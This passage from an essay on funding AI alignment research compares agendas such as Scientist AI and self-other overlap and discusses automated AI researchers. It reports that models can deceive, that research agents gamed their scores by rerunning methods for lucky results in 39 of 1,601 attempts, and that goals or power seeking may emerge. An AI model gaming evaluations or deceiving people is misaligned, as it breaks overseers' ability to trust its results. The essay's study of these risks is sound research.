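If all the agendas share the assumption, the funder has to pay for twenty to get the same chance of success as ten unrelated ones, and no number of agendas can raise that chance above 30%.

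Variety can make up for lower odds of success. The tenth agenda that depends on the shared assumption raises the chance of at least one success by about 1.2 percentage points. An unrelated agenda would add as much with only a 1.4% chance of success, less than half the chance of the agenda it replaced. This arithmetic underlies Dung and Mai's preference for methods that fail for different reasons.

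Any ten of these agendas have an expected 0.3 successes, whether or not they share assumptions. Alignment funders should still care about shared assumptions, because the first method that works is probably worth far more than the second. Shared assumptions would not matter to a funder who valued every success equally.

Agendas can look very different and still share an assumption. Dung and Mai found that six of the seven alignment methods they examined could fail if AI systems generalized from their alignment training in dangerous ways. The exception was Bengio's Scientist AI. A funder who backed the other six would be relying on safe generalization in every grant. Funders could find some of this overlap by asking each applicant which assumptions, if false, would make their idea fail, and comparing the answers.

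### Two ideas under examination

The usual signs of promise apply in alignment too, including a clear obstacle to overcome, results that outsiders can reproduce and a test that could prove the idea wrong. A funder should also ask whether the method would work on much more capable systems, whether success could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities and whether researchers can finish the work in time.

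Scientist AI, the idea behind Bengio's LawZero, would explain what it observes, answer questions and state how uncertain it is, without pursuing goals. It could help with research or check the actions that an ordinary AI agent proposes.

Bengio's fame is weak evidence that a new design will work. The main obstacle is capability. Dung and Mai expect systems trained this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future. A funder could fund a small version first and test whether it spots an agent's harmful actions better than an ordinary model of the same cost. If it didn't, the funder would have found a serious weakness before anyone paid for a full system.

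The approach looks strongest for more capable systems, because a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone. But Dung and Mai warn that goals may emerge anyway in a sufficiently capable system, and that people could misuse a system even if it has no goals. Such a system could speed up dangerous research as well as useful research. Someone might also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. The full version would probably take many years, since its designers want to train it from scratch, but a version that checks other systems might be ready sooner. Dung and Mai think public money would suit the approach best, because governments are under less pressure to keep up with competitors.

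AE Studio's self-other overlap, which trains a model to represent itself and others more similarly, looks better by the usual signals. It is cheap to test and has reduced deception in one experiment, which a skeptical team could repeat with different scenarios.

The case for self-other overlap is less convincing for much more capable systems. A useful assistant has to keep track of what it knows and what its user knows, so a very capable system might relearn the distinction between self and other, or keep it in a form that the researchers don't measure. AE Studio's preference for methods that also make models more capable could speed up dangerous AI, but self-other overlap slightly reduced the models' abilities.

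A funder could reasonably pay for a small test of each idea and wait for the results before funding more. The two ideas also make a good pair, because one depends on changing the internal workings of ordinary models and the other on replacing those models.

A longer timeline can offset an agenda's higher chance of success. Suppose one agenda has a 3% chance of success and needs three years, and another has a 6% chance and needs ten. If there is a 20% chance that dangerous systems arrive within three years and a 60% chance that they arrive within ten, both agendas have a 2.4% chance of succeeding in time. The slower one is the better choice if its partial results would be useful, or if AI systems could finish the work faster.

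### What automated researchers change

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much alignment work AI systems can already do. They had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received scores based on three to five public tests. The rules barred agents from using the test questions or copying the behavior of a stronger model.

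The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

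The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from their scores and keep the best of about 150 methods, while the people couldn't revise their ideas. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be too high, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20% for six human researchers, but the agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20%.

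The agents rarely tried anything unusual, and 98% of their methods for reducing excessive agreement with users used one published technique. Chen and colleagues then ran agents that could use a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. In a separate test on simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on excessive agreement.

Human guidance has had mixed effects. Chen and colleagues found similar results in 30 runs that started from a person's idea and 30 that didn't. In an earlier study by Wen and colleagues, nine agents worked on training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Agents assigned different starting directions did much better than agents without assigned directions, which soon converged on a few ideas. Guidance may have mattered less in Chen and colleagues' study because published research already contained good methods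 for the faults they studied.

In Kitcher's model, if agents did the work of another 100 mainstream researchers but couldn't help the minority program, the best split of the 100 people would change from 73 in the mainstream and 27 in the minority program to 23 in the mainstream and 77 in the minority program. Automating measurable work therefore strengthens the case for paying people to work on neglected problems that have no good test. This argument would fail if agents could do both kinds of work equally well.

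It also raises the standard for some neglected ideas. Self-other overlap now has to compete with the cheap methods that agents found for reducing deception. A funder could ask AE Studio to show that its method does better on the same tests, or that it still works where the others fail.

Agents need a score to work toward, so funding a trustworthy test for a neglected problem may be better than funding another attempt to solve it. Theorists could also write up their ideas clearly and publish working code, so that agents find them. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial review of published research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, down from 29.4%. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, but writing up an idea clearly takes little effort.

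Good scores don't guarantee useful research. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Anthropic's training system, and it produced no clear improvement. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Both studies come largely from Anthropic, which sells the model that did the work, so outside replication would help.

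Bowkis and colleagues expect the harder problem to come later, when agents choose the research directions and combine the evidence themselves. Agents that share the same training may make the same mistakes, so a hundred reports that agree could be worth only a few independent opinions. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people left in charge to "a funding body" that judges the results of its grants. They think people judge some tasks badly, including deciding which directions deserve resources. Automation could therefore give funders far more proposals to read without making it easier to choose among them.

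### Few funders and new donors

Few funders pay for alignment research, so it matters whether they judge ideas independently. Suppose a good but strange idea has a 20% chance of convincing any one funder. If five funders judge it independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will fund it. If all five rely on the same adviser, the chance is 20%.

Staff at AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI may become important donors if they sell shares and give away part of the proceeds. The amount will depend on share prices, when they can sell and how many give, so research groups would be unwise to plan around any particular figure.

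These donors would know a lot about current AI systems, and could spot practical flaws in a proposal that other donors would miss. But many of them learned to think about alignment in the same few workplaces. If they also ask the same advisers where to give, hundreds of new donors could fund as narrow a range of ideas as two or three would. They may be least likely to fund ideas that assume their employer's approach is wrong, or research that could lead governments to restrict the company whose shares paid for the grants.

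Adding independent funders also makes harmful grants more likely. If each of five funders has a 10% chance of mistakenly backing a project that speeds up dangerous capabilities, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. Funders can reduce this risk by sharing warnings about possible harm before anyone decides, while still judging separately whether an idea is promising. They should also tell each other what they have funded. Otherwise each sees only part of what the others are doing, and they may crowd onto the easier projects, as the scientists did in Muldoon and Weisberg's model.
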